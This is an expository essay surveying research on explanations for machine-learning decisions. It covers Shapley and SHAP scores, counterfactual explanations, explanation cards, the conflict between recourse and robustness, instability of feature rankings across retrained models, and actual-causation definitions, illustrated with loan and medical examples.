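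Attribution can require a similar amount of computation, however. Computing exact Shapley values for ten features by brute force also means considering 1,024 sets of known features. If the unknown values come from 100 people in the dataset, that requires roughly 100,000 model evaluations. Faster algorithms exist for some models, and approximations for the rest, but the user still gets an average over changes she may not care about. Answering a precise question often takes much less computation. An applicant who wants to know how a raise of 5,000 would change the output, with everything else unchanged, needs one more run of the model.

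Direct queries also have limits. Sampling can miss a narrow region where the model behaves differently, and a query that changes only income doesn't show what happens if a new job also resets the applicant's years of employment. The most practical obstacle is that the applicant, unlike the bank, usually can't run the model at all.

### What an explanation adds to the prediction

If the applicant has to rely on what the bank gives her, we can ask what she learns from an explanation beyond the decision itself. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this question into a definition. Let 𝓕 be the set of models that the user considers possible. Once she learns the output for her own input x₀, she can discard every model that would have returned a different output, which leaves the set 𝓕_predict. Once she also receives the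 explanation, she can discard every model that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, 𝓕_explain.

Discarding a few models is not enough. The definition calls an explanation informative if it makes the remaining set less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right].$$

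To calculate this, we draw n people at random from the population, with features x₁ to xₙ, and toss a coin for each to get a label σᵢ of +1 or −1. We then find the model in the set whose outputs best match these random labels, and average the quality of the match over many draws. If the set contains only one model, matches and mismatches cancel out and the complexity is 0. If it contains models that can fit any labels, the complexity is as high as possible, and the user has no idea how the model treats other people.

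An explanation that just repeats the output fails this test, although it is perfectly faithful. So does a plausible story invented without looking at the model. The gradient of a linear model passes, because together with the output it identifies the model exactly. But if the set contains every differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative. We can prove this by taking whichever function best fits the random labels and bending it in a region around x₀ too small to contain any of the people drawn. The function can then have any gradient we like at x₀ and still fit the labels as well as before.

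Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree (a model that sorts people through a series of threshold questions), and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as a limit on the depth of the tree or on how fast the output can change. Whether an explanation is informative therefore depends on what the user knows about the model as well as on the method. For example, the gradient of a polynomial is informative to a user who knows that the degree and coefficients are bounded, but not to one who doesn't.

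Günther and colleagues go too far when they conclude that, without such guarantees, current local explanations are "meaningless". Their definition counts only what a user learns about the model's behaviour across the population, not what she learns about a single point. A counterfactual explanation such as "you would have been approved with savings of 14,000 and everything else unchanged" can be true and exactly what an applicant with 4,000 wants to know, even if it tells her nothing about anyone else. Its weakness is that she is unlikely to end up at exactly that point.

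### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that tells a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000 that she needs a balance of $14,000. She plans to earn $55,000 a year, save $5,000 of it each year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that being two years older and earning more won't undo the benefit of the savings, but the bank's counterfactual explanation doesn't guarantee this. Nor does it guarantee that a balance of $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000, which she probably also assumes.

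An explanation card is a short document that gives such guarantees where they exist and warns the user where they don't. The most important guarantee for a counterfactual is a region of stability, a range of values for each feature within which the model would still approve her. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative even if the model could be any continuous function with outputs between 0 and 1. A counterfactual without one is uninformative, unless the same change would also work for all applicants within some range of her current feature values.

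A guarantee that more savings never hurt is not enough by itself, because it covers only increases in savings from the counterfactual, with every other feature fixed. The applicant's other features will not all stay fixed, since her age will change at her next birthday.

Their sample card comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, a rejected applicant should open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount would also work, as long as he doesn't open a checking account, and his housing and other loans make no difference. A new job or another dependant, however, could change the decision. This is far more useful than a bare counterfactual, but it was easy to produce because the conditions on each branch of a decision tree define a region where the output stays the same. For a neural network, someone would have to find that region another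 way.

SHAP needs more help. The condition here is local stability, meaning that within some region around the input, the score of feature j never moves by more than a tolerance εⱼ. Because the scores always add up to the output minus the average output, the output can't move by more than the sum of the tolerances:

$$|f(x)-f(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d .$$

If a patient's predicted risk is 0.7 and two features each have a tolerance of 0.1, the risk for everyone in the region lies between 0.5 and 0.9. With ten such features, the bound would be 1 in either direction, which excludes no possible risk because risk always lies between 0 and 1. Completeness can therefore support a prediction about nearby cases, but only if the provider knows how the scores behave throughout the region.

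Even stable scores can mislead about the effect of one feature. Doctors may see a dependence plot, which shows the score of a feature such as age for many patients of different ages. In one example from Günther and colleagues, based on a heart-disease dataset, the scores for age rise with age, but the prediction for one patient falls as the researchers increase that patient's age in the input. A doctor looking at the plot would naturally conclude that the predicted risk rises too.

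For example, suppose a model computes f(a, b) = 2a − 3ab, the baseline is (0, 0), and b stays at 1. The Shapley value of a is then a/2, and that of b is −3a/2.

| Input (a, b) | Score of a | Score of b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | −3 | −2 |

Doubling a doubles its score, from 0.5 to 1, but also lowers the score of b by 1.5. The output falls, even though a plot of the scores of a shows only the rise in a's score.

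The plot would be accurate if the model were additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of each feature. Few useful models are additive everywhere, but some come close within a small region. Günther and colleagues show how to check this using the variance of each feature's score among people in the region who have the same value of that feature. If this variance is on average at most ε for each of the d features, an additive model can approximate the original in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is at most 0.1.

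The proposed card for doctors shows the dependence plot for a patient and the 50 most similar patients in the data. For each of these patients, the provider varies the feature, reruns the model and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to what the model would do if the lines are close together, but not at all if they are far apart, as they were for some patients and models in the paper.

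These dotted lines come from direct queries and would answer the doctor's question without any Shapley values. They describe only the patients the provider tested, so other patients could fall outside them. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misreadings, and they admit that the SHAP card is more technical than the loan card. A doctor with a few minutes per patient might prefer a single curve showing how this patient's predicted risk changes with age.

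They suggest that cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, which gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The recipient would have to be able to trust the card, but the company that writes it also controls the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how an auditor or a group of users could pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check whether these are consistent with one another, and prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes. A region of stability would at least give such a group a definite claim to check, since one rejected applicant inside the region would prove the card wrong.

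## Should similar inputs and similar models receive similar attributions?

The regions of stability on the explanation cards show an applicant how far her circumstances can change before the bank's advice stops being valid. Many researchers want a related property, that similar cases get similar scores. This can mean robustness to input changes, where two applicants whose incomes differ by a few euros get nearly the same scores from the same model, or robustness to retraining, where one applicant gets nearly the same scores after the bank retrains its model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* makes the same distinction and derives upper bounds on how much the scores of removal methods can change in each case.

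The two properties serve different goals. An applicant who wants recourse needs advice that still holds if her circumstances change slightly or the bank retrains its model before she applies again. A scientist who uses scores to learn about a disease mainly needs them to stay similar when the model is retrained. Someone who wants a faithful account of one model needs neither property, since faithful scores have to change wherever the basis for the model's predictions changes.

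### Advice that has to jump

Recourse and robustness to input changes seem to belong together, but Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that they can conflict. They treat a list of scores as an arrow. A positive score tells the user to raise a feature, a negative score tells her to lower it, and the relative sizes give the proportions. The user can move by at most a distance δ, possibly under constraints, such as that her age cannot fall. Let T(x) be the set of points within her reach that would give her a good enough result. An attribution method φ is recourse sensitive if, for every x where T(x) is not empty,

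$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

Under this definition, the arrow only has to point towards at least one reachable point that would satisfy the user. It can be any length, and if several directions work, the method may return any of them. If the user can't reach such a point, the method may return anything. A counterfactual explanation that names the nearest satisfactory point always meets the definition.

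Fokkema and colleagues define robustness as continuity: the scores change as little as we like if the change in x is small enough. They prove that, for any δ above zero and each of a wide range of goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. These goals include getting accepted, raising a credit score by a set amount and cutting a probability by a set percentage. The theorem excludes goals that the user can never reach or has always reached already, and it requires a line of permitted changes longer than δ.

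One of their examples is a website that checks profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a transport card from the Dutch railways. The website accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. In a simplified version, x is the brightness of the person minus that of the background, and the website requires x² to be at least 1. A user can change x by at most 1.2.

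| Current x | Distance to −1 | Distance to 1 | Directions that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Left |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Left and right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Left and right |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Left and right |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Right |

At −0.5 the score must be negative, because only a move to the left can succeed, and at 0.5 it must be positive. At every point in between, at least one direction works, so the score can't be zero, which would mean leaving a rejected picture as it is. But a continuous score that starts negative and ends positive has to pass through zero. The score must therefore jump somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2, where both directions work.

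The jump can be tiny because arrows can have any length. For example, a method could return x everywhere except at 0, where it returns 0.001. Its scores are almost continuous, yet users on either side of 0 get opposite advice. If the advice also states how far to move, the jump is large, because the nearest accepted picture is 0.99 to the left for a user at −0.01 and 0.99 to the right for a user at 0.01.

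The conflict also depends on how far people can move. If the limit is 0.8 instead of 1.2, nobody between −0.2 and 0.2 can get a picture accepted. Their scores can take any value, including zero, so a method that returns x is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Fokkema and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single feature. If nobody is satisfied to begin with, a method can have both properties exactly when we can send everyone who has recourse either left or right without the two groups touching.

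### How familiar methods fail

No attribution method can both be continuous and give recourse for every model. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input, is always continuous, so it must sometimes fail to give recourse. For the model x², its score is 2x. If a user wants to raise the output, this score gives the right direction everywhere except at 0, where it is zero even though a move in either direction would help.

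Integrated Gradients fails over a wider range. Fokkema and colleagues use the model e^(−x²), which peaks at 0, with 0 as the baseline and a user who wants to lower the output. The score is the output minus 1, so it is negative everywhere except at the baseline. Suppose the user is at 2, where the output is about 0.02, and can move up to 1.5 in either direction. If she follows the negative score and moves left to 0.5, the output rises to 0.78, whereas moving right would have lowered it. This example is less about robustness than about the sign of a complete score, which doesn't predict the effect of a change.

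For LIME and SHAP, Fokkema and colleagues ran the picture check on variants of a single greyscale icon. They show two rejected pictures that a user could fix by darkening the background. For the first, the gradient-based methods pointed in the right direction. LIME did too when it divided the picture into regions automatically, but not when the researchers marked the person and the background by hand. SHAP also failed. For the second picture, every method failed. LIME with the hand-marked regions gave all pixels the same large positive score, SHAP gave them all the same barely visible negative score, and the other methods gave them all zero. A uniform score doesn't help the user because brightening or darkening every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast. The pictures are artificial, so the test shows that these methods can fail but not how often.

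Counterfactual explanations give recourse but lack continuity. Suppose a model with two features rejects everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. The shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so two people just either side of the centre must move in opposite directions, even though their features are nearly the same.

Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most non-trivial models, because adding a squared feature to a linear model is enough to cause it. When the advice is the nearest counterfactual in an unconstrained accept-or-reject problem, the points where it jumps take up no volume. But everyone near such a point has a neighbour with very different advice, and in extreme cases everyone could be near one. Fokkema and colleagues don't estimate how many real applicants are.

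### Giving more than one answer

One solution is to use a simpler model. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, each person has a single nearest accepted point, which changes smoothly as their inputs change. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few more complicated ones do.

Another option is to describe the input differently. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for everyone whose picture the website rejects, because the decision depends on contrast in a simple way, though the user still has to work out whether to lighten or darken the background.

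The most promising idea is to report every direction that works. In the picture example, a user at −0.3 would see "left", a user at −0.1 "left or right" and a user at 0.3 "right". The list still changes at −0.2 and 0.2, so the method is robust only in a weaker sense, but users on either side of a change always share an option. The method no longer has to choose between two good answers, which was the cause of the problem. Fokkema and colleagues offer this only as a preliminary thought. With many features there may be infinitely many directions, so someone would again have to choose which ones to show. If a method can't have both properties, they prioritise recourse over robustness.

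### Should explanations be robust at all?

A more basic objection to robustness is that explanations should show instability where it exists. Suppose a model approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000 and rejects everyone else, and the baseline is an income of 60,000. An applicant with 39,990 gets a score of −1 for income, and one with 40,010 gets 0. No complete method could give them similar scores, because the model's outputs for them differ by 1. The scores should differ, since a developer needs to know that the output jumps at 40,000. A method that hid the jump would be more plausible, because people find steady explanations convincing, but less faithful.

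This objection is strong against undisclosed smoothing, but smoothing can also help answer a legitimate question. For the wavy function x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), SmoothGrad with moderate noise returns almost exactly 1, which is a better guide than the gradient for someone who plans to change x by 0.1. The smoothed score is accurate for a neighbourhood, and it misleads only a user who thinks it describes a single point.

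The usual argument for similar attributions is equal treatment. As Fokkema and colleagues put it, we may reason that similar users should get similar options for recourse. This is a good reason to report every direction that works, because users at −0.01 and 0.01 have the same two options, and telling each of them about a different one creates a difference that isn't in the model. But it is a poor argument for similar explanations when the model gives similar people different results. The applicant with 39,990 can reasonably complain about the bank's sharp cutoff, but only if her explanation reveals it.

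A deeper argument for robustness comes from the philosophy of causation. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim sensitive if it is true but would be false in somewhat different circumstances. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. It would also have shattered if she had thrown a little earlier, or on a windier day, so the claim that her throw broke the bottle is insensitive. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. The claim that her scratch caused the bottle to break is sensitive, because the breaking depended on the scratch only through Billy's promise.

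Woodward argues that people find highly sensitive claims odd, misleading or shallow as explanations, even when they accept them as true. He means this as an empirical claim about ordinary judgement, but supports it mainly with examples. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* says the idea had a major influence on later experiments about how people judge causes.

He suggests that people value insensitive causes because such causes give them control. A would-be murderer can choose between a poison that kills in almost any circumstances and one that kills only in special circumstances. If he doesn't know whether the special circumstances hold, he may do better with the first, even if the second is more likely to kill when they do. A loan applicant similarly needs advice that works across many combinations of age and employment.

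Woodward also distinguishes two conditionals behind a causal claim: the effect would occur if the cause did, and it would not occur without the cause. He argues that people care more about how widely the first holds, but a removal score tests only the second. Suppose removing an unpaid debt from an application changes the decision from rejection to approval. The score doesn't show whether the bank would reject people with that debt at most incomes or only at this applicant's. By Woodward's standard, "because of the debt" is a much better explanation if the bank would reject them at most incomes.

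None of this supports a method that returns steady scores whatever the model does. Sensitivity is a property of the relation between cause and effect. Woodward holds that whether the relation survives changes in circumstances is an objective matter, once we have specified which changes to consider. If the relation is fragile, the explanation should say what it depends on. The nose-scratching story makes sense once we hear about the promise, and "a higher income would have got you approved" becomes safe advice once the bank adds "provided you have not just changed jobs".

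Which changes matter depends on the subject. Woodward notes that economists don't worry if a generalisation would fail after brain surgery, but do worry if it would fail after a change in prices. For a loan applicant, a birthday or a new job matters, but a new banking law probably doesn't. Continuity is a poor substitute for this judgement, because it concerns only tiny changes and treats every feature alike. The best response to both sides is therefore to report the effect for this input and the range of ordinary circumstances in which it holds.

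### Equally good models that disagree

An attribution also depends on the training run. In the postcode example, 40 of the 100 retrained models used postcode, and the rest relied on income. A list that ranks income above postcode is right for 60 of the models and wrong for the other 40.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

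- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, some model in the class gives the first a higher score and another gives the second a higher score. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. To see why, suppose a ranking of two such features, income and postcode, is all three. Because it is complete, it puts one of them first, say income, and because it is stable, it does so for every model. But some model gives postcode the higher score, and a faithful ranking must put postcode first for that model, which is a contradiction.

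The proof is correct but follows almost directly from the definitions. If two models rank their features differently, no single ranking can match both, whether or not the features are correlated. The more substantial argument is about why we should expect models to differ. Caraker and colleagues show that if two features are interchangeable in the data, and the class of models has no built-in preference between them, then swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. Correlated features need not be interchangeable, so the theorem covers less than the phrase "under collinearity" in the preprint's subtitle suggests.

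Their experiments confirm this. They trained 50 models on measurements of breast tumours using XGBoost, a program that builds models from many decision trees. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, worst perimeter and worst area, swapped places in the importance ranking 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped places only 2% of the time. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs of features was unstable. XGBoost produced the same ranking every time when its random sampling of rows and columns was turned off.

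The preprint also surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 models for each. In 68% of them, at least one pair of correlated features was ordered differently from the majority in more than 10% of the models. Instability is therefore common, but a dataset counts even if its only unstable pair is unimportant. In the tumour experiment, some of the instability came from changing the test data along with the seed. By the same 10% standard, 37% of all pairs were unstable when both changed, compared with 23% when the test data stayed fixed.

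In a simulated lender's data with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models the researchers used. Each reason could be correct for the model it came from, so the disagreement matters to an applicant mainly if the bank retrains its model before she applies again. It matters more to a regulator, who may want to know why the bank's choice among equally accurate models should determine which reason applicants are given.

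Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to confirm that their theorems follow from their assumptions. The main theorem assumes the Rashomon property, so other arguments must show that real models have it. The same three independent researchers wrote the theorems, wrote the Lean proofs with an AI coding assistant, and ran the experiments, so the empirical figures in particular still need an outside check. The preprint also misdescribes *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* as proving that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although Integrated Gradients does.

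The preprint's remedy is to train many models with different seeds and average the scores, which produces ties between interchangeable features. Like the list of all directions that work, this no longer requires a single answer. According to the preprint's summary, averaging over 25 models brings the rate of swaps below 1%, and it did on simulated data. But averages over 25 models still swapped the two tumour measurements 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero for averages over 50 models, but there were only 50 models in all, so only one average uses each of them once, and there is no second one to compare it with.

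Averaging also makes the scores describe the training procedure rather than any one model. Suppose each of the 100 retrained models gives a score of ½ to the one feature it uses and 0 to the other. The averages are 0.3 for income and 0.2 for postcode, although no single model has those scores. They are useful to a developer who wants to know what the training procedure tends to produce. They would mislead the rejected applicant, because they give her postcode a score of 0.2 when the model that rejected her never used it.

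## Do theories of actual causation fit people's why-questions better?

An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" wants to know what produced one decision the bank has already made. She can't learn this from scores averaged over 100 retrained models or from the average effect of income across all applicants. Philosophers distinguish the general tendency of one variable to affect another from the actual cause of a particular event. Smoking causes lung cancer in general, but asbestos may have caused a particular smoker's cancer. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that most causal inference estimates the effects of a given cause, while theories of actual causation look for the causes of a given event. A why-question also starts from the event, which makes these theories a natural basis for explanations.

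### But-for causes and the Halpern-Pearl definition

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. To apply this but-for test to a model, we change one feature and leave the others alone. If some new value changes the output, the feature's actual value was necessary for that output. A feature's value is sufficient if keeping it fixed keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take.

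The but-for test fails when two causes are present and either would be enough on its own. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of grass that gets wet while it is raining and a sprinkler is running. The model for this is "a or b", with both inputs true. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so the test finds no cause, although the grass would have stayed dry with neither rain nor sprinkler.

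Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, proposed a definition that deals with such cases. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) sums up the idea: A is a cause of B if A is a but-for cause of B under some appropriate condition. Mothilal and colleagues adapt the original version to the inputs of a model. The value of a feature, or of a set of features, is an actual cause of the output if it meets three conditions:

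1. The input has this value, and the model returns this output.
2. There is some setting of the other features, not necessarily the real one, under which the actual value still gives this output but some other value doesn't.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

For "a or b", we can set b to 0. The output then depends on a, so a is an actual cause. By the same argument, b is too.

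However, if we allow any setting of the other features, too many features count as causes. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with an unpaid debt, and also everyone who is both self-employed and under 25. It refuses a self-employed 40-year-old who has an unpaid debt. The original definition counts her self-employment as a cause, because it would have been decisive if she had been 24 and free of debt. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) lets us hold other features only at their actual values, which makes the debt the only cause. For "a or b", the modified definition counts the pair as the cause, and a and b as parts of that cause.

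If a model's inputs don't affect one another, the causes under the modified definition are the minimal sets of features whose change would alter the output. A counterfactual explanation with no unnecessary changes therefore identifies one actual cause, though there may be others.

Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under the original, updated and modified definitions. But he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right, only that it is useful. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) cites nine works that define actual causation. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds another definition for sequences of decisions, where changing an early decision also changes the circumstances of later ones. A bank that promises applicants "the causes" of a decision therefore has to say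 which definition it uses.

### A refusal with three contributing features

Mothilal and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a model that returns 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. Suppose that an output of 1 means refusal, and that x₁, x₂ and x₃ are an unpaid debt, a recent change of job and a recent house move, each coded 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. All three apply to our applicant, so her total is 0.6.

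Without the debt, her total would be 0.2 and the bank would approve her, so the debt is necessary for the refusal. Without the job change, or without the move, the total would be 0.5 and the bank would still refuse her, so neither is necessary. No single feature is sufficient, since even the debt contributes only 0.4, but the debt is sufficient together with either of the others. Under the original Halpern-Pearl definition, all three features are causes. Under the modified definition, the debt is one cause, and the job change and the move together are another.

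To calculate Shapley values with a baseline of zeros, we add the features one at a time and see which one turns approval into refusal. The debt does so in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others does so in one, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This calculation mixes necessity with sufficiency, because a feature that enters first gets credit only if it is sufficient by itself, and one that enters last gets credit only if it is necessary for the refusal. The debt's score of 2/3 therefore doesn't show whether the debt was necessary or whether it was sufficient.

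| What the applicant asks | Answer | Idea behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which single change would have got me approved? | Clearing the debt | Necessity |
| What if I couldn't have cleared the debt? | Keeping both the old job and the old address | A joint cause |
| Was the debt enough on its own? | No, only with the job change or the move | Sufficiency |
| Did the move play any part? | Yes, although removing it alone would have changed nothing | The Halpern-Pearl definition |
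| How much of the refusal does each feature account for? | 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 | Shapley values |

The question about the move matters most to someone who wants to contest the decision. If the law forbade the bank from considering house moves, the but-for test would reveal no violation in this case. Yet the move still counts against her in the model, and a move would change the outcome for an applicant who has a debt but has not changed jobs.

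### Are the highest-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Few features of realistic models are strictly necessary or sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues measure the degree of each. For a feature with actual value a and a model with output y*, they define

$$\alpha=\Pr(x_j=a\text{ is a cause of }y^*\mid x_j=a,\;y=y^*),$$

$$\beta=\Pr(y=y^*\mid x_j\leftarrow a).$$

Here α measures necessity, β measures sufficiency, and the arrow means that we set the feature to a. In the loan example, suppose each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we count only but-for causes. The debt then has an α of 1, because every refusal depends on it, and a β of 3/4. The job change and the move each have an α and a β of 1/2.

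Exact values take too much computation for larger models, so Mothilal and colleagues estimate them with programs that search for counterfactual explanations. To estimate a feature's necessity, they let the program change only that feature and record what share of the requested counterfactuals it finds. To estimate its sufficiency, they let the program change every feature except that one and record how far the share falls compared with a search that can change them all.

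They applied these measures to the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, in 200 cases from each of three datasets. Adult-Income (census records) and LendingClub have 8 features each, and German-Credit has 20. On German-Credit, none of the top three had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. LendingClub has one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company bases on credit score and other factors. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases, and changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to find one counterfactual. Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit. With DiCE, a search program that looks for varied counterfactuals, sufficiency was below 20% even for the loan grade.

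Mothilal and colleagues conclude that top-ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. Higher-ranked features were still generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. The main exception was the feature LIME ranked second on Adult-Income, usually education.

Their measures also make the features look weaker than they are. On German-Credit, they contrast the low necessity of each top feature with the almost 100% success rate of the features outside the top three, but the program could change 17 of those at once. The programs also had to find up to eight different counterfactuals per case, and a yes-or-no feature can change in only one way. If the program must find four, such a feature can't score above 25%, even if it is a but-for cause of every decision. The sufficiency measure is just as strict. In the loan example, a program that keeps the debt fixed can still reverse the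 refusal by removing the other two features, so the measured sufficiency of the debt is 0, although its β is 3/4. Still, the experiments show that changing a top-ranked feature often doesn't change the decision, so the top of the list is poor advice for an applicant.

The results are harder to explain away for a hospital model with 222 features, which predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted. Changing only the feature LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing only the first or second. In about 26% of cases, this third feature was the triage nurse's rating of how severe the patient's condition was, an important consideration in admission. Part of the gap may arise because the rating has several levels, so the program can change it in more ways than it can change a yes-or-no complaint.

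Counterfactuals can also rank features by how often each one changes. Mothilal and colleagues compare the methods on a model that returns 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with input (1, 1). LIME gives the features scores of 0.34 and 0.07, roughly in line with their weights. DiCE gives them 0.975 and 0.967, because lowering either feature far enough reverses the decision. On the German-Credit dataset, the two features that DiCE ranked highest in 98% of cases were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. A list headed "most important features" could mean the features with the largest weights or the features that can reverse the decision.

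### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee and colleagues try to keep a single score for each feature while respecting actual causation. Their counterfactual Shapley values compare the case as it happened with what would have happened in the same case if some features had taken the values of a person drawn at random from the population. The value of a set of features Z is

$$v(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y-Y_{Z\leftarrow Z'}\mid\text{everything observed about this case}\,\big],$$

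where Z′ stands for the random person's values and the second Y is the outcome this case would then have had. Averaging each feature's contribution over all orders gives the scores. Because the calculation changes sets of features as well as single ones, it gives credit to both the rain and the sprinkler.

One of their examples shows how counterfactual Shapley values differ from causal Shapley values, which average over people. Alice gets a flu shot but catches flu anyway. The shot prevents flu in 90% of people, 9% would not catch it either way, and 1% catch it with or without the shot. One person in ten gets the shot. The conditional and causal Shapley values of Alice's shot are both −0.81, because the shot greatly reduces the average risk. But Alice caught flu despite the shot, so she must belong to the 1%. The shot made no difference to her, and its counterfactual Shapley value is 0.

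Lee and colleagues demand three properties of any score:

- Causal admissibility: a feature gets 0 if changing it could not have affected the outcome in any situation consistent with the observations.
- Explanatory power: a feature gets a nonzero score whenever some admissible method would give it one. This rules out a method that returns 0 for everything.
- Normality: if two features have the same effect, the more unusual one gets the larger score.

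They prove that counterfactual Shapley values have all three, except that explanatory power can fail in rare cases where effects cancel out. Suppose a feature lowers the outcome by 1 directly and raises it by 2 through another feature. Its total effect is +1, but its score is 0 because the score averages the total effect with the direct effect of −1. An extended version of the method also reports the variance of the contributions, which reveals the hidden effect.

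In one experiment, two classifiers read coloured digits whose hue was correlated with the digit. One converted the images to greyscale and so couldn't use hue. Conditional Shapley values were identical for the two classifiers. Causal Shapley values differed, but for the ordinary classifier they gave credit to hue even for zeros, which were all white. The counterfactual values were 0 for the greyscale classifier and, for the ordinary classifier on white zeros, lay in a range that included 0. These results match what an informed engineer would expect, but Lee and colleagues tested no users.

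Counterfactual Shapley values are the same as marginal Shapley values if the question is only about a known model whose inputs don't affect one another. Both methods replace some inputs with a random person's values and keep the rest. Although one starts from the actual input and the other from the average, the scores match once we average over all orders. The loan applicant would therefore learn nothing new about the bank's model. The advantage of counterfactual Shapley values is in answering questions about the world, such as whether Alice's shot or an applicant's higher income would have changed her own outcome.

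Those questions require a causal model of the world, and Lee and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot replace it. If all variables are binary and every combination occurs, observing the population doesn't narrow the possible range of a counterfactual Shapley value at all, because one causal model that fits the data gives the highest possible value and another gives the lowest. Experiments can narrow the range, as they did for the coloured digits. Lee and colleagues leave open how to compute the scores for large systems.

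### Which alternatives count as normal?

Whether a feature counts as a cause depends on which alternative value we compare it with. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a classifier that chooses an outing with a friend. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountains on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. "Because it was freezing" is true compared with a hot day, when the classifier would have picked the beach, but false compared with a mild day, when it would still have picked the cinema.

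Amgoud and Cooper count part of the input as a necessary reason only if replacing it with any other value would change the decision. The decision in the cinema example has no such reason, and they prove that no method can find one for every decision. *Mathematical Explanations* instead builds the contrast into the definition, so that one value rather than another causes one outcome rather than another, but someone still has to choose the alternative value.

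Lee and colleagues base the choice on frequencies in the population. In their example, a forest fire needs both lightning and oxygen. Suppose lightning is present 1% of the time and oxygen 99%, independently. The counterfactual Shapley values are then about 0.985 for lightning and 0.005 for oxygen. This fits the psychological work they rely on. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller held that a cause "must be an event that could easily have been otherwise".

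The same rule can mislead an applicant. In the refusal with three features, imagine that 90% of applicants have an unpaid debt, while only 10% have changed jobs and 10% have moved, all independently. The debt's score then falls from 0.67 to 0.07, and the job change and the move get 0.38 each. The debt now ranks last, although clearing it is still the only single change that would have got her approved. These scores suit someone who asks what was unusual about her case, but they are worse for recourse than the simple but-for test.

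They also depend on whom we count as the population. If the bank compares her with the people it approved, few of whom have debts, her debt may return to the top. Neither comparison is wrong, but a bank that prefers not to discuss a feature could choose a group in which that feature is common.

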